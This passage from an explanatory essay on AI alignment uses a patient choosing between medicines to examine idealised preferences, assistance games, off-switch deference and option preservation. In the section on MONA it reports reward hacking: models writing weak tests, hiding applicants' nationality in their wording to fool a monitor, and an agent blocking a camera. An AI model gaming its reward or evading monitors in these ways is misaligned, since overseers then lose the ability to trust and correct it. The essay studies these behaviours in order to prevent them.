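The theorem measures errors in bits, so a translation with a small error can still badly distort values if a rare case matters a lot. Suppose Alice's variable records whether a disaster has occurred, and disasters have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The total uncertainty about this variable is only about 0.011 bits, so a translation that never detected the disaster would have a smaller error than the one in the coin example. But if the disaster had a utility of −100,000, ignoring it would change an option's expected utility by 100, which is the whole difference between success and failure on the patient's scale.

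Natural latents also do not exist for every pair of observables, and those that exist depend on the data. If someone painted all the tulips blue, the old definition of a tulip would stop working. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* contrasts flowers with things that were polite in Victorian society, a category an outsider would struggle to learn from a few examples. Much of what people value may be similarly hard to learn. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the research for having too few concrete examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. This criticism is fair, since coins and flowers are very different from dignity or a good life.

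### What carries over for the patient

The result is encouraging for the patient's existing concepts. Suppose the patient thinks of the illness as whatever makes this week's symptoms resemble last week's, and either week's symptoms are enough to show that they have it. The illness is then approximately a natural latent. If the adviser's molecular model predicts the same symptoms, and its variables fully explain the connection between the two weeks, those variables must determine whether the patient is ill in the patient's own sense. The value the patient places on being cured can therefore carry over, even if the adviser has no variable called "illness". The theorem does not identify the right combination of molecules, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that matching words to latents would still be hard work.

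The theorem's first assumption, that both parties make the same predictions, does not hold for the third effect. The adviser expects certain signs of the effect in 20 of every 100 people, while the patient has no expectations about them. Even if the effect were a perfect natural latent in the adviser's model, the patient's model might have no counterpart to it. If the adviser managed to convey the concept, the patient would know what the effect was but would not yet have a value for it.

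The adviser can still translate the familiar parts of the third effect, such as bad sleep and missed work. Suppose the patient's known values put these losses at −15 in total, and the rest of the effect adds *r*. The new medicine is then worth 64 + 0.2 × (−15 + *r*), or 61 + 0.2*r*, and is better than the old one only if *r* is above −5. An adviser that counted only the translated part would treat *r* as 0 and recommend the new medicine by one point. Even a mild dislike of the experience itself would reverse that recommendation, and the adviser cannot work out *r* from the patient's old concepts.

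## Should present preferences count, or those a person would have once aware?

A patient who fears the unknown may prefer one medicine even though the adviser predicts that they would prefer the other once they understood its effects. The cautious patient thinks the new medicine is more likely to succeed than the old one (0.56 against 0.5) but gives it a 0.20 chance of an effect they cannot describe. If *u*\*(*x*), the utility of the unknown, is −50 on the scale where success is 100 and failure 0, the new medicine is worth 56 − 10 = 46 to this patient and the old one 50. The adviser agrees with the probabilities but knows that the unknown effect is the third effect. It predicts that the patient would value that effect at −10 once they understood it, so the new medicine would be worth 56 − 2 = 54.

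An adviser should therefore recommend the old medicine if the patient's present preferences count, but the new one if the preferences the patient would have once aware count instead.

Present preferences seem the safer guide here only because this patient is fearful. A curious patient with *u*\*(*x*) at 20 would value the new medicine at 60 and take it. If the adviser predicts that this patient would value the third effect at −70 once aware of it, the medicine is worth only 42 to them. Anyone who thinks the adviser should respect a patient's fear has to explain whether it should respect curiosity too.

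Some of the fear counts on either view. If the patient would spend weeks worrying about unknown effects, the worry is a consequence they can already describe and dislike. If that worry lowers the new medicine's value by 5 units, the medicine is worth 49 even on the adviser's prediction, and the old one is better. The two views differ on the rest of the fear, which concerns the effect itself.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

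The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in the 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that people cannot work out the value of some experiences before having them. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019) introduces the problem with an invitation to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted are delighted, but they tell you that only a vampire can understand what it is like, and the change may have distorted their judgement.

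Paul's argument combines two kinds of change. An experience is epistemically transformative if having it is the only way to learn what it is like, as with seeing colour for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes what someone fundamentally cares about. Paul thinks having a child is often both. People commonly decide whether to have one by imagining life as a parent and comparing it with life without children. If they cannot know what being a parent would be like, they cannot give it a value or make the comparison. They also cannot rely on their present values, because those may change.

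Paul allows that people can choose rationally on other grounds, such as wanting an heir or a new experience for its own sake. The patient could likewise turn down the new medicine because the third effect might stop them working. But if the effect is a new kind of experience, neither −50 nor −10 is the patient's own judgement of what it would be like. On Paul's view, the adviser could ask whether the patient wants to discover what such an effect is like, and *u*\*(*x*) comes closer to answering that question than the adviser's prediction does.

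Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies, including Elizabeth Harman's point that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling already has some evidence about parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate an experience's value even if they do not know what it is like. In their example, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience but cannot describe it, and this seems reason enough to look. Paul answers that someone who looks for this reason is not choosing based on what the experience is like, and that an authentic choice requires people to assign the value themselves. This moves the dispute from whether the choice can be rational to whether it is the person's own.

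### Uncertainty about one's own utilities

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew proposes treating ignorance of one's own utilities like any other uncertainty. Each possible state of the world then specifies how much the person would value the outcome. In *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, Pettigrew (2017) gives an example in which 10 per cent of parents value being a parent at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. Someone with no other evidence could use these proportions as probabilities for their own utility. The expected utility of becoming a parent is then 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. If remaining childless is worth 0, this person should not apply to adopt, even though 70 per cent of parents are glad they have children.

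This method suits an unaware patient well because possible utilities are just numbers. The patient can consider that they might value the third effect at 20 or at −70 without having the concept of it. Suppose that, among people who have had the effect, half value it at 20, three in ten at −20 and two in ten at −70, all on the patient's scale. The average is −10, and the adviser's prediction could have come from this average. If the patient has no better evidence, Pettigrew's method also gives −10, so the adviser should recommend the new medicine.

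Paul objects that a person who relies on such statistics is letting other people's values determine the choice. Pettigrew replies that the person is using other people's values as evidence about their own. Suppose you read that 70 per cent of people in a survey greatly value being parents, and then learn that those people disagree with you about almost everything else. You would stop relying on the survey, which you would have no reason to do if you were deferring to the majority.

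The reply is convincing, but it shows how much depends on finding the right comparison group. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives the example of a survey in which half of those who gave birth found the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural did. A woman who does not know whether she will decline an epidural cannot claim to know that her chance is one half. Similarly, the patient may not know which of their characteristics affect how people feel about the third effect, and if the medicine is new, the adviser may not either.

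### Deferring to a more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree with Paul that these experiences are unusual, but explain them as awareness growth. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness that still allows them to function, or may find that their child's sociability affects how much they enjoy spending time with other people. They could not have weighed these possibilities before having a child, because they were unaware of them.

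Steele and Stefánsson think that rational planning is still possible. Their principle, Awareness Reflection, concerns how a person should now value an outcome on the assumption that they will later value it in a particular way. If greater awareness is the only relevant change in them, the present value should match the later one. When the person is unsure what they will think, they should usually take an average:

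*v*(*f*(*E*)) = Σ P(*v*ᵢ⁺) × *v*ᵢ⁺(*f*(*E*))

Here *f*(*E*) is the outcome of option *f* if event *E* occurs, *v* is the person's present valuation, and each *v*ᵢ⁺ is a valuation they might have once more aware. Given the three possible valuations above, the patient should value the unknown effect at −10. The fear behind *u*\*(*x*) does not affect this value unless it reflects an expectation that unknown effects will turn out badly. Steele and Stefánsson call it "a far last resort" to value an unknown outcome by one's general attitude to the unknown.

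The formula assumes that the person's probabilities for the events will not change. Suppose instead that the patient expects one of two equally likely discoveries. Either the effect has a probability of 0.1 and they will value it at 30, or it has a probability of 0.3 and they will value it at −50. The average probability is still 0.2 and the average value still −10, but the effect's average contribution to the new medicine's value is (0.1 × 30 + 0.3 × −50)/2 = −6, instead of −2. If the average chance of success stays at 0.56, the new medicine is worth exactly 50, no better than the old one. Steele and Stefánsson's more general principle covers such cases by averaging these contributions instead of the values.

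Steele and Stefánsson suggest estimating the probabilities of future valuations by looking at other people who are more aware and at one's own past surprises, sorted by type of decision. A person might have found, for example, that surprises after a change of career were sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. This is more useful than assuming that everything unexpected is bad, but a patient who has never had an unfamiliar side effect may have little evidence to use.

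"Once aware" is also ambiguous, since it could mean understanding an effect or having experienced it. Suppose people who understand the third effect but have never had it would put it at −40, while people who have lived with it put it at −10. The new medicine is worth 48 on the first figure and 54 on the second. If living with the effect simply taught people what it was like, Steele and Stefánsson would have the patient use −10. But people also adapt to bad circumstances, and those who have lived with the effect may rate it as less bad because they have lowered their expectations. Steele and Stefánsson recommend deferring only to future selves who are more enlightened, but we can't tell from the ratings alone which group is more enlightened.

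Pettigrew allows a compromise in which the person takes a weighted average of their utilities at different times. If the −40 gets a weight of β and the −10 gets the rest, the new medicine is better as long as β is less than two thirds. Choosing the weights is difficult. It seems reasonable for a left-wing voter to give little weight to the right-wing views they might hold in old age. But someone who decides against having children only because a parent's values differ from their present ones seems to favor their present values for no good reason. Paul has objected that this method treats a person's future self like a third party.

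### Advice from an ideal self

Long before the debate about transformative experience, some philosophers defined what is good for a person as what that person would want if better informed. Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive exposure to all the relevant available information "in an ideally vivid way", according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. On this account, what is good for a person is whatever satisfies those desires.

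On a simple version of this idea, a fully informed patient would not want to read about the new medicine, since they would already know everything about it. Yet reading about it could still do the actual patient good. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by imagining that a person, A, becomes A+, who has full information and complete powers of imagination. He then considers what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" in A's actual circumstances (quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, 2007). A+ is therefore an adviser to A rather than a model for A to imitate. A+ might want the actual patient to read about the medicine, or to take the old one if worry would make the new one unbearable.

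Coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, extends the approach to all of humanity. An AI system would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act on those wishes where they agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Railton's theory defines what is good for one person, while Yudkowsky's proposal is a goal for an AI system. Both favour the new medicine for the patient if the adviser's −10 is right and nothing else the patient would learn changes the comparison.

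### Can one person judge every life?

In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel challenged the assumption that anyone could know what an ideal judge would need to know about very different lives. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate, describes two ways the judge might sample these lives. A judge who lives them one after another and remembers them all would bring knowledge to each life that the person living it lacks, and so may not experience it as that person would. A judge who forgets each life before starting the next avoids this problem, but may reach conflicting verdicts at different times, and it is unclear how to combine them.

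Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in *Review of “Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good”*. Choosing between flavours of ice cream does not normally change what you like, but choosing between a life of sympathy for others and one of determined insensitivity does, because each life develops some sensibilities and suppresses others. A judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled character on which to base a preference.

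Rosati also argued that the ideal self may be a stranger whose wishes do not matter to the actual person. Suppose someone hurts friends by pointing out their faults. The ideal self needs empathy to understand the hurt, but a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of themselves would want. The philosopher David Velleman distinguished imagining what Napoleon saw at Austerlitz from imagining being Napoleon, which leaves nothing of oneself in the scene. His distinction suggests why the gap between the actual and ideal selves can be hard to close, since someone may be able to picture the life of a very different future self without being able to take up that self's point of view.

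The most promising reply to Rosati is to require the person to have less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to theories that require a person to know everything about their options, and might not apply to a theory that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. Stephen Campbell similarly argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati's separate objection that ideal-self theories identify people with their current motives and so cannot help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts personal ideals among those motives, so an ideal self can take into account who the person hopes to become.

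The adviser only has to imagine the same patient with one more concept, not a patient who has sampled every possible life. This more aware patient is much less likely to be a stranger to the actual one. Railton's device also helps, because the more aware patient advises the actual patient about that patient's real circumstances. The objections are stronger if the patient would have to live with the third effect to understand it, and doing so would change what they care about.

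### When the order of learning matters

Even with one new concept, there may be no single answer to what the patient would think once aware. Suppose the patient learns two things about the third effect, how unpleasant the early weeks are and how well people live with it later. The early weeks alone would lead the patient to value it at −50, and the later years alone would lead them to value it at 10. The patient forms a view from whichever they learn first, then moves a quarter of the way towards the value suggested by the other:

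| What the patient learns | Value after the first lesson | Value after both | Value of the new medicine | Better medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early weeks, then later years | −50 | −35 | 49 | old |
| Later years, then early weeks | 10 | −5 | 55 | new |

The patient ends up with the same information in each row but prefers a different medicine.

A defender of ideal-self theories could reply that this patient gives too much weight to first impressions, and that an ideal patient would not. That is a good answer if the lessons are facts and there is a correct way to combine them. It is less convincing if the lessons are experiences, because living through one may change the person who then has the other. The adviser could average the two results, which gives −20 and favours the new medicine. But ten lessons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and giving them all equal weight would need its own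 justification. The ideal of coherent extrapolated volition suggests a more cautious rule: rely on a prediction only if it comes out much the same however the person learns.

Real preferences are often this fragile. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people construct many preferences while answering questions about them. People are more likely to favour a treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. Their preferences can also depend on the order of questions, and on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. This is a problem for Brandt too, because two equally vivid and accurate presentations may leave someone with different desires. Making a choice can also change preferences, mostly when the original preferences were weak or uncertain,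 as the patient's would be.

The philosopher David Enoch raises the more basic question of why anyone should idealise preferences at all. *Against utilitarianism* quotes his comparison of idealisation to making sure that a watch has a good battery. Checking the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery could not make the reading wrong. Similarly, if there is already a fact about how much the third effect matters to the patient, better information should help the patient find it. But if the patient's own valuation creates that fact, it is less obvious why the informed valuation should have more authority than the present one.

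One reason to count the preferences a patient would have once aware is that the patient may want them to count. People often prefer not to have their choices determined by ignorance, and the patient can have this preference now, without the concept of the third effect. The adviser would then serve a present preference by relying on its prediction of a future one. However, a patient can also reasonably want their fear to count, and the theory of idealised preferences does not show that this would be a mistake. Preferences about which preferences to follow can also change, so they do not always settle whether present or future preferences should prevail.

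### Giving up a fixed target

Some recent work on AI alignment gives up the search for a single set of preferences that a system should satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats informed preferences as only a partial solution. They work when a person's preferences change because the person has learned something or reasoned better. But values can also change through drift, deliberate effort or a transformative experience, and then the later preferences may not be better informed in any sense. Serving current preferences is also risky, because a system may manipulate them to make them easier to satisfy.

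Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose AI system should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant does not assume that it knows what a person prefers, and it recognises that some options may not be comparable. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make the most informed decision possible without claiming to know which option is best. It also lets the person's values develop without manipulating them. In the patient's case, the adviser should therefore not simply act on either −50 or −10.

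This is sensible advice for an assistant that can discuss the choice with the person. But the assistant still has to weigh present preferences against future ones when it recommends something or decides what to mention first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the exact standards for society to decide.

Kanwal and Tran focus on how preferences change. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values, all of which can develop as a person uses an AI system. The system would try to improve the person's wellbeing within five constraints:

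- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers, for example between the patient's wish to avoid a frightening effect and their commitment to getting well enough to support a family.
- Reflective endorsement means that the person should not regret what happened when they judge it by the preferences they have at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far, and how fast, the system moves the person's preferences compared with a baseline.
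- Epistemic integrity requires the system not to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences.
- Empowerment requires the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

Reflective endorsement favours the new medicine if the patient would later accept the third effect. Without the limit on influence, it would also allow an adviser to recommend the medicine and then talk the patient into being glad about it. A stricter rule, which Kanwal and Tran attribute to earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, approves a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. If staying on the old medicine counts as doing nothing, the new one fails this test because, given the patient's present fear, it is worse than the old one. Kanwal and Tran think following this rule would often mean doing nothing.

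Kanwal and Tran's constraints are hard to apply to someone who is unaware. A patient with no belief about the third effect has no factual error to correct, so an adviser could satisfy epistemic integrity while leaving the patient unaware. The limit on influence needs a baseline, and if the baseline is no intervention, the patient may never form a preference about the third effect to compare against. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education, and a good doctor's explanation might serve as one here. If patients who hear that explanation typically put the effect at −20, an adviser whose patients end up at 20 has moved them by 40 points. But this baseline is available only if a doctor understands the effect well enough to explain it.

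## When should an AI defer to a person who does not see every outcome?

An adviser that has estimated what a patient would want still has to choose whether to act on that estimate or leave the decision to the patient. Researchers often study this choice with assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant has to learn it from what the person does.

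Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game in Minecraft, where the assistant helps to build a house without seeing the design, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from about 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71 to 80 per cent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions. In one case the assistant built the walls too tall, saw the player break a block, and lowered the rest. This correction was informative because the player knew what the finished house should look like, whereas a person who is unaware of an outcome has no such picture to correct from.

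### Why waiting for approval pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0 to the person, and the action is worth *U*, which the person knows but the robot does not.

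| Robot's choice | If *U* is positive | If *U* is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | *U* | 0 |

Waiting is right in both columns, whereas acting and switching off are each right in only one. The expected value of waiting is therefore E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), the expected value of the better alternative. If the robot assigns equal probability to *U* being 2 or −2, acting and switching off each have an expected value of 0, and waiting has an expected value of 1. Even a robot that is almost certain the action is good loses nothing by waiting, though it gains very little.

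The result assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking and that the person chooses well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also model adults who sometimes choose wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. Waiting is then best only if the robot is uncertain enough about *U* to outweigh the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

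Designers could get a robot to defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the robot would also be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

### When the approver cannot conceive of an effect

Unlike the toddler, who reasons badly, an unaware person may reason well from an incomplete list of outcomes. Suppose a plan has a familiar benefit worth 1 and an effect the person has not conceived of. The assistant can model the effect but does not know how the person would value it once aware of it. That value is equally likely to be +1 or −3, so the whole plan is worth either 2 or −2. The person sees only the benefit, so they approve the plan in both cases.

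| Assistant's choice | If the person would value the effect at +1 | If the person would value it at −3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the unaware person | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Explain the effect, then ask | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Asking the unaware person is no better than acting or stopping without asking, because their answer does not depend on how they would value the effect. Their approval gives information only about what they can conceive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that when a human's choice is unrelated to *U*, a robot has no more reason to wait for it than for a random event such as a lightning strike.

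As with the ratings of the office assistant, a system that assumes the person knows about the effect will wrongly treat their approval as proof that the plan is worth 2.

Asking someone who is unaware of the effect can also be worse than stopping. If only one person in ten would welcome the effect, the plan is worth −1.6 on average, but an unaware person still approves it. Stopping is worth 0, and explaining the effect before asking is worth 0.2.

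Explaining also takes time and may cause worry or confusion. If it costs *c*, explaining is worth 1 − *c* in the original case, so it is worthwhile only if *c* is below 1. More generally, if *p* is the probability that the person would welcome the effect, explaining is better than both acting and stopping when

*c* < 2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.9, acting is worth 1.6 and explaining is worth 1.8 before subtracting *c*, so the limit on *c* falls to 0.2. The more confident the assistant is about the person's values, the less reason it has to explain. An overconfident assistant would therefore skip explanations that people needed.

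The same calculation works for the patient. Suppose again that half of patients would value the third effect at 20, three in ten at −20 and two in ten at −70, and that a good explanation would show each patient which group they belonged to. If everyone takes the new medicine, as unaware patients do, it is worth 62 on average. After an explanation, the patients at −70 take the old medicine instead, and the average rises to 64. By this measure, the adviser should explain the effect unless doing so costs the patient more than 2 points. (Whether the patient is entitled to an explanation whatever it costs is a question about consent.)

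### Assistants that know more than the person

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study cases in which the person and the assistant each know something the other does not. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code works on. All four combinations are equally likely:

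| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Person has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and the two share the same interests.

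Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. The results are less intuitive when each side knows something relevant that the other does not. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the person more precise information makes the best assistant ask less often, so an assistant that asks more is not always more helpful.

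They also prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is a best policy in which it always defers. This seems to favour explaining first, but it assumes that both sides already know every state that could occur. The person deleting files knows that code can be incompatible, just not whether this code is. A patient without the concept of the third effect might receive the adviser's message and not understand it. (Garber and colleagues also discuss an "unaware" person, but they mean one who ignores what the assistant's decision to ask reveals.)

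Even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may have reason to withhold information. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) describe a person choosing from a list of software versions, some of which will not work with their other programs. If the assistant knows which ones will not work but cannot say so, the best it can do is hide them. If the two can communicate freely, it no longer needs to. However, Emmons and colleagues point out that in practice communication takes time and effort, and that people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other.

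Withholding detail can also help someone who makes mistakes. In another of their examples, one of two commands is better than the other by either 1 or 7, with equal chance. A short summary tells the person only which command is better, while the full manual also states by how much. The person makes more mistakes when the difference seems small. With the summary, the expected difference is always 4, and the person gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, they get 3.86. An adviser could use the same reasoning to justify never mentioning the third effect, by saying it would make the patient's decision harder. Other people would find it difficult to tell whether this was for the patient's benefit.

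The penalty for asking matters even when the person understands all the relevant concepts. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a collapsing shelf bracket. Taking an item from the shelf is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator cannot see the bracket and thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the shelf is unsound. She would therefore approve, because her expected value for taking the item is 49. Asking her would lower the payoff by 100 and change nothing else, so the robot does not ask, and the stack falls.

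The outcome is different if the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The request is then a warning, and the operator stops the robot. Asking is worthwhile if the probability that the operator would object to the hazard is above 100/840, or about 0.12, regardless of how common hazards are.

An agreed warning could also help an unaware patient, because they would not need to know what the problem was, but it would be less useful than an explanation. In the earlier plan example, the assistant does not know who would welcome the unconceived effect, so it would have to warn everyone. People who always stopped after a warning would get 0, while people who understood the effect would get 1 on average. A warning works as well as an explanation only if the assistant already knows that the effect is bad for the person it is warning.

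### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

An assistant could also learn during training to avoid plans that people do not understand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose each step to increase the total reward that follows. It may therefore find a plan that earns high reward in a way its designers never considered and would not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

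In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding each step separately. A step's reward combines its immediate result with an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, and does not depend on what actually happens later. A step that sets up a later trick therefore earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks the step is a good idea.

They compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments:

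- A language model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to its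 decisions.
- In a simple grid world, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw the box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent did not.

The overseer did not have to anticipate any of these tricks, so the method gives some protection against what the overseer fails to foresee. But it cannot prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected test answers. Also, when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated results instead of the overseer's prediction in a further loan experiment, the model went back to using nationality.

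The method also gives up good strategies that no overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a mistake until they saw how well it worked, so an overseer would probably not have rewarded it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered the method unnecessary for the AI systems of the time and intended it for much more capable ones. A system trained with the method could still outperform people, because recognising a good plan is easier than thinking of one.

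Under MONA, an overseer gives no approval to a plan whose only benefit is one they cannot conceive, but still gives approval for a familiar benefit when the plan also has a harm they cannot conceive. An overseer who knew only what the patient knows would therefore reward the adviser for recommending the new medicine. MONA removes the incentive to pursue effects that the overseer cannot foresee, but those effects can still occur as by-products.

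### Reasons to defer anyway

An unaware person may still know a lot that the assistant does not. Suppose the familiar part of a plan is worth 2 or −2 to the person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The unconceived effect is again worth +1 or −3. Acting without asking is worth −1 on average, and stopping is worth 0. Asking the unaware person is worth 0.5 on average, because they reject the plan when its familiar part is bad. Explaining the effect first raises this to 0.75, so most of the benefit of deferring is available without an explanation.

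The assistant's model could also be wrong to predict the unconceived effect, but this is a weaker reason to rely on an unaware person's approval than it first seems. Suppose the assistant is convinced that a plan with a benefit of 1 has an effect the person would value at −3. If the assistant defers, the person approves the plan and gets 1 if the effect doesn't exist, or −2 if it does. Stopping the plan gives 0, so deferring is better only if the assistant is wrong more than two thirds of the time. However, an assistant with a faulty model may also misjudge how often it is wrong, and if thousands of patients use the same assistant, it could repeat one mistake with all of them.

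Another reason to defer is that the patient may have a right to decide. Garber and colleagues note that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, so an assistant that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff may be acting badly. The function could include how much the patient values making their own medical decisions. But the patient could deny that better predictions give a machine any authority over their body, and increasing the payoff would not resolve that objection.

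Deferring is also less risky if the person can change course later. Suppose the plan worth 2 or −2 runs ten times, and the person recognises the effect after the first run and continues only if they like it. On average, the first run is worth 0 and the other nine are worth 9 in total, so deferring is worth 9, compared with 10 for explaining the effect at the start. If the effect is permanent or the person never notices it, this advantage disappears.

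Whether later correction works also depends on how the assistant interprets it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The shape the person wants needs a block at the side next, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot initially gives the right shape a probability of 0.25 and interprets each move as if the person were working alone. A block at the side raises that probability only to 0.4, and a block on top points to the wrong shape, so the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. A robot that assumes people choose moves partly to communicate can avoid this mistake.

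The case against deferring is that it can look like oversight without providing any. The patient may approve the new medicine without considering the effect that matters most. Deferring also gives an assistant that seeks approval a reason to influence the approver. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that even a MONA agent has an incentive to make its next step look good to whoever judges it.

These arguments support a patient's right to refuse more strongly than they support relying on a patient's approval. The adviser should accept a refusal, even though an unaware patient will sometimes turn down something they would have liked. But if the adviser expects an important effect that the patient has not conceived of, it should not rely on approval alone. It should explain the effect if it can. If it cannot, it has more reason to go ahead when the patient can notice the effect and stop than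 when the effect is permanent.

### Keeping options open

An assistant can also help by making sure the person still has a choice once they understand more. In the patient's case, being able to choose after learning about the third effect is worth 64, while taking the new medicine now is worth 62. If the patient will understand the effect in a month, waiting is better as long as a month on the old medicine loses the patient less than 2 points. The assistant can recommend waiting without knowing what the patient will decide, because the patient would probably also prefer to have that flexibility.

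*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) turns this idea into a training method. An agent pursues its main objective but is penalized for changing how well it could achieve a range of other objectives. Agents avoided harmful side effects without a list of what to avoid, even when the researchers chose those other objectives at random. The reasoning is that an action that preserves the agent's ability to achieve many arbitrary objectives will often preserve its ability to achieve the right one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends this by adjusting the strength of the penalty as the agent operates, with formal guarantees about how often the agent exceeds its limits.

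The penalty measures what the agent could do, which may not match what the person could do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure the person's power directly. For each possible goal, the AI system estimates the chance *C* that the person would achieve it if they wanted to, counting later success for less. With the value they suggest for one parameter, the person's power is

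*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

A person who is certain to achieve whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has 0 bits, because the measure gives more weight to reliable options.

The goals are sets of states in the AI system's own model, so they can include outcomes that the person has not conceived. This suits someone whose awareness will grow. However, the system also needs to predict how the person would pursue each goal, and it is unclear how anyone would pursue a goal they cannot conceive. If the system assumes that they would manage as well as an aware person, its calculations show no benefit in telling them about the option. It seems more realistic to assume that they would miss the option, in which case telling them increases their power and the system has a reason to explain.

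Keeping options open is a poor rule when someone wants to commit to something. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that has fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child. An assistant should not discourage them from having children for that reason. Waiting can also close options, for example if the patient's illness becomes untreatable during the extra month on the old medicine.

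Preserving one person's options can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated assistants that helped one user in an environment shared with a bystander. The bystander lost power in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending heavily on the assistant's objective and abilities. Heitzig and Potham try to limit this problem by giving more weight to people with less power.

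The reason to delay in the patient's case is that they have not yet been able to consider the third effect. If they understand it and still want a treatment that rules out all the others, the adviser has no reason to keep those alternatives open against their wishes.

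## How can an AI tell people about new possibilities without steering them?

An adviser that decides to explain the third effect still has to choose what to say about it and what else to mention. These choices can influence the patient even if every statement is true. Disclosure, which means telling a person about a possibility they had not conceived, also differs from giving them evidence.

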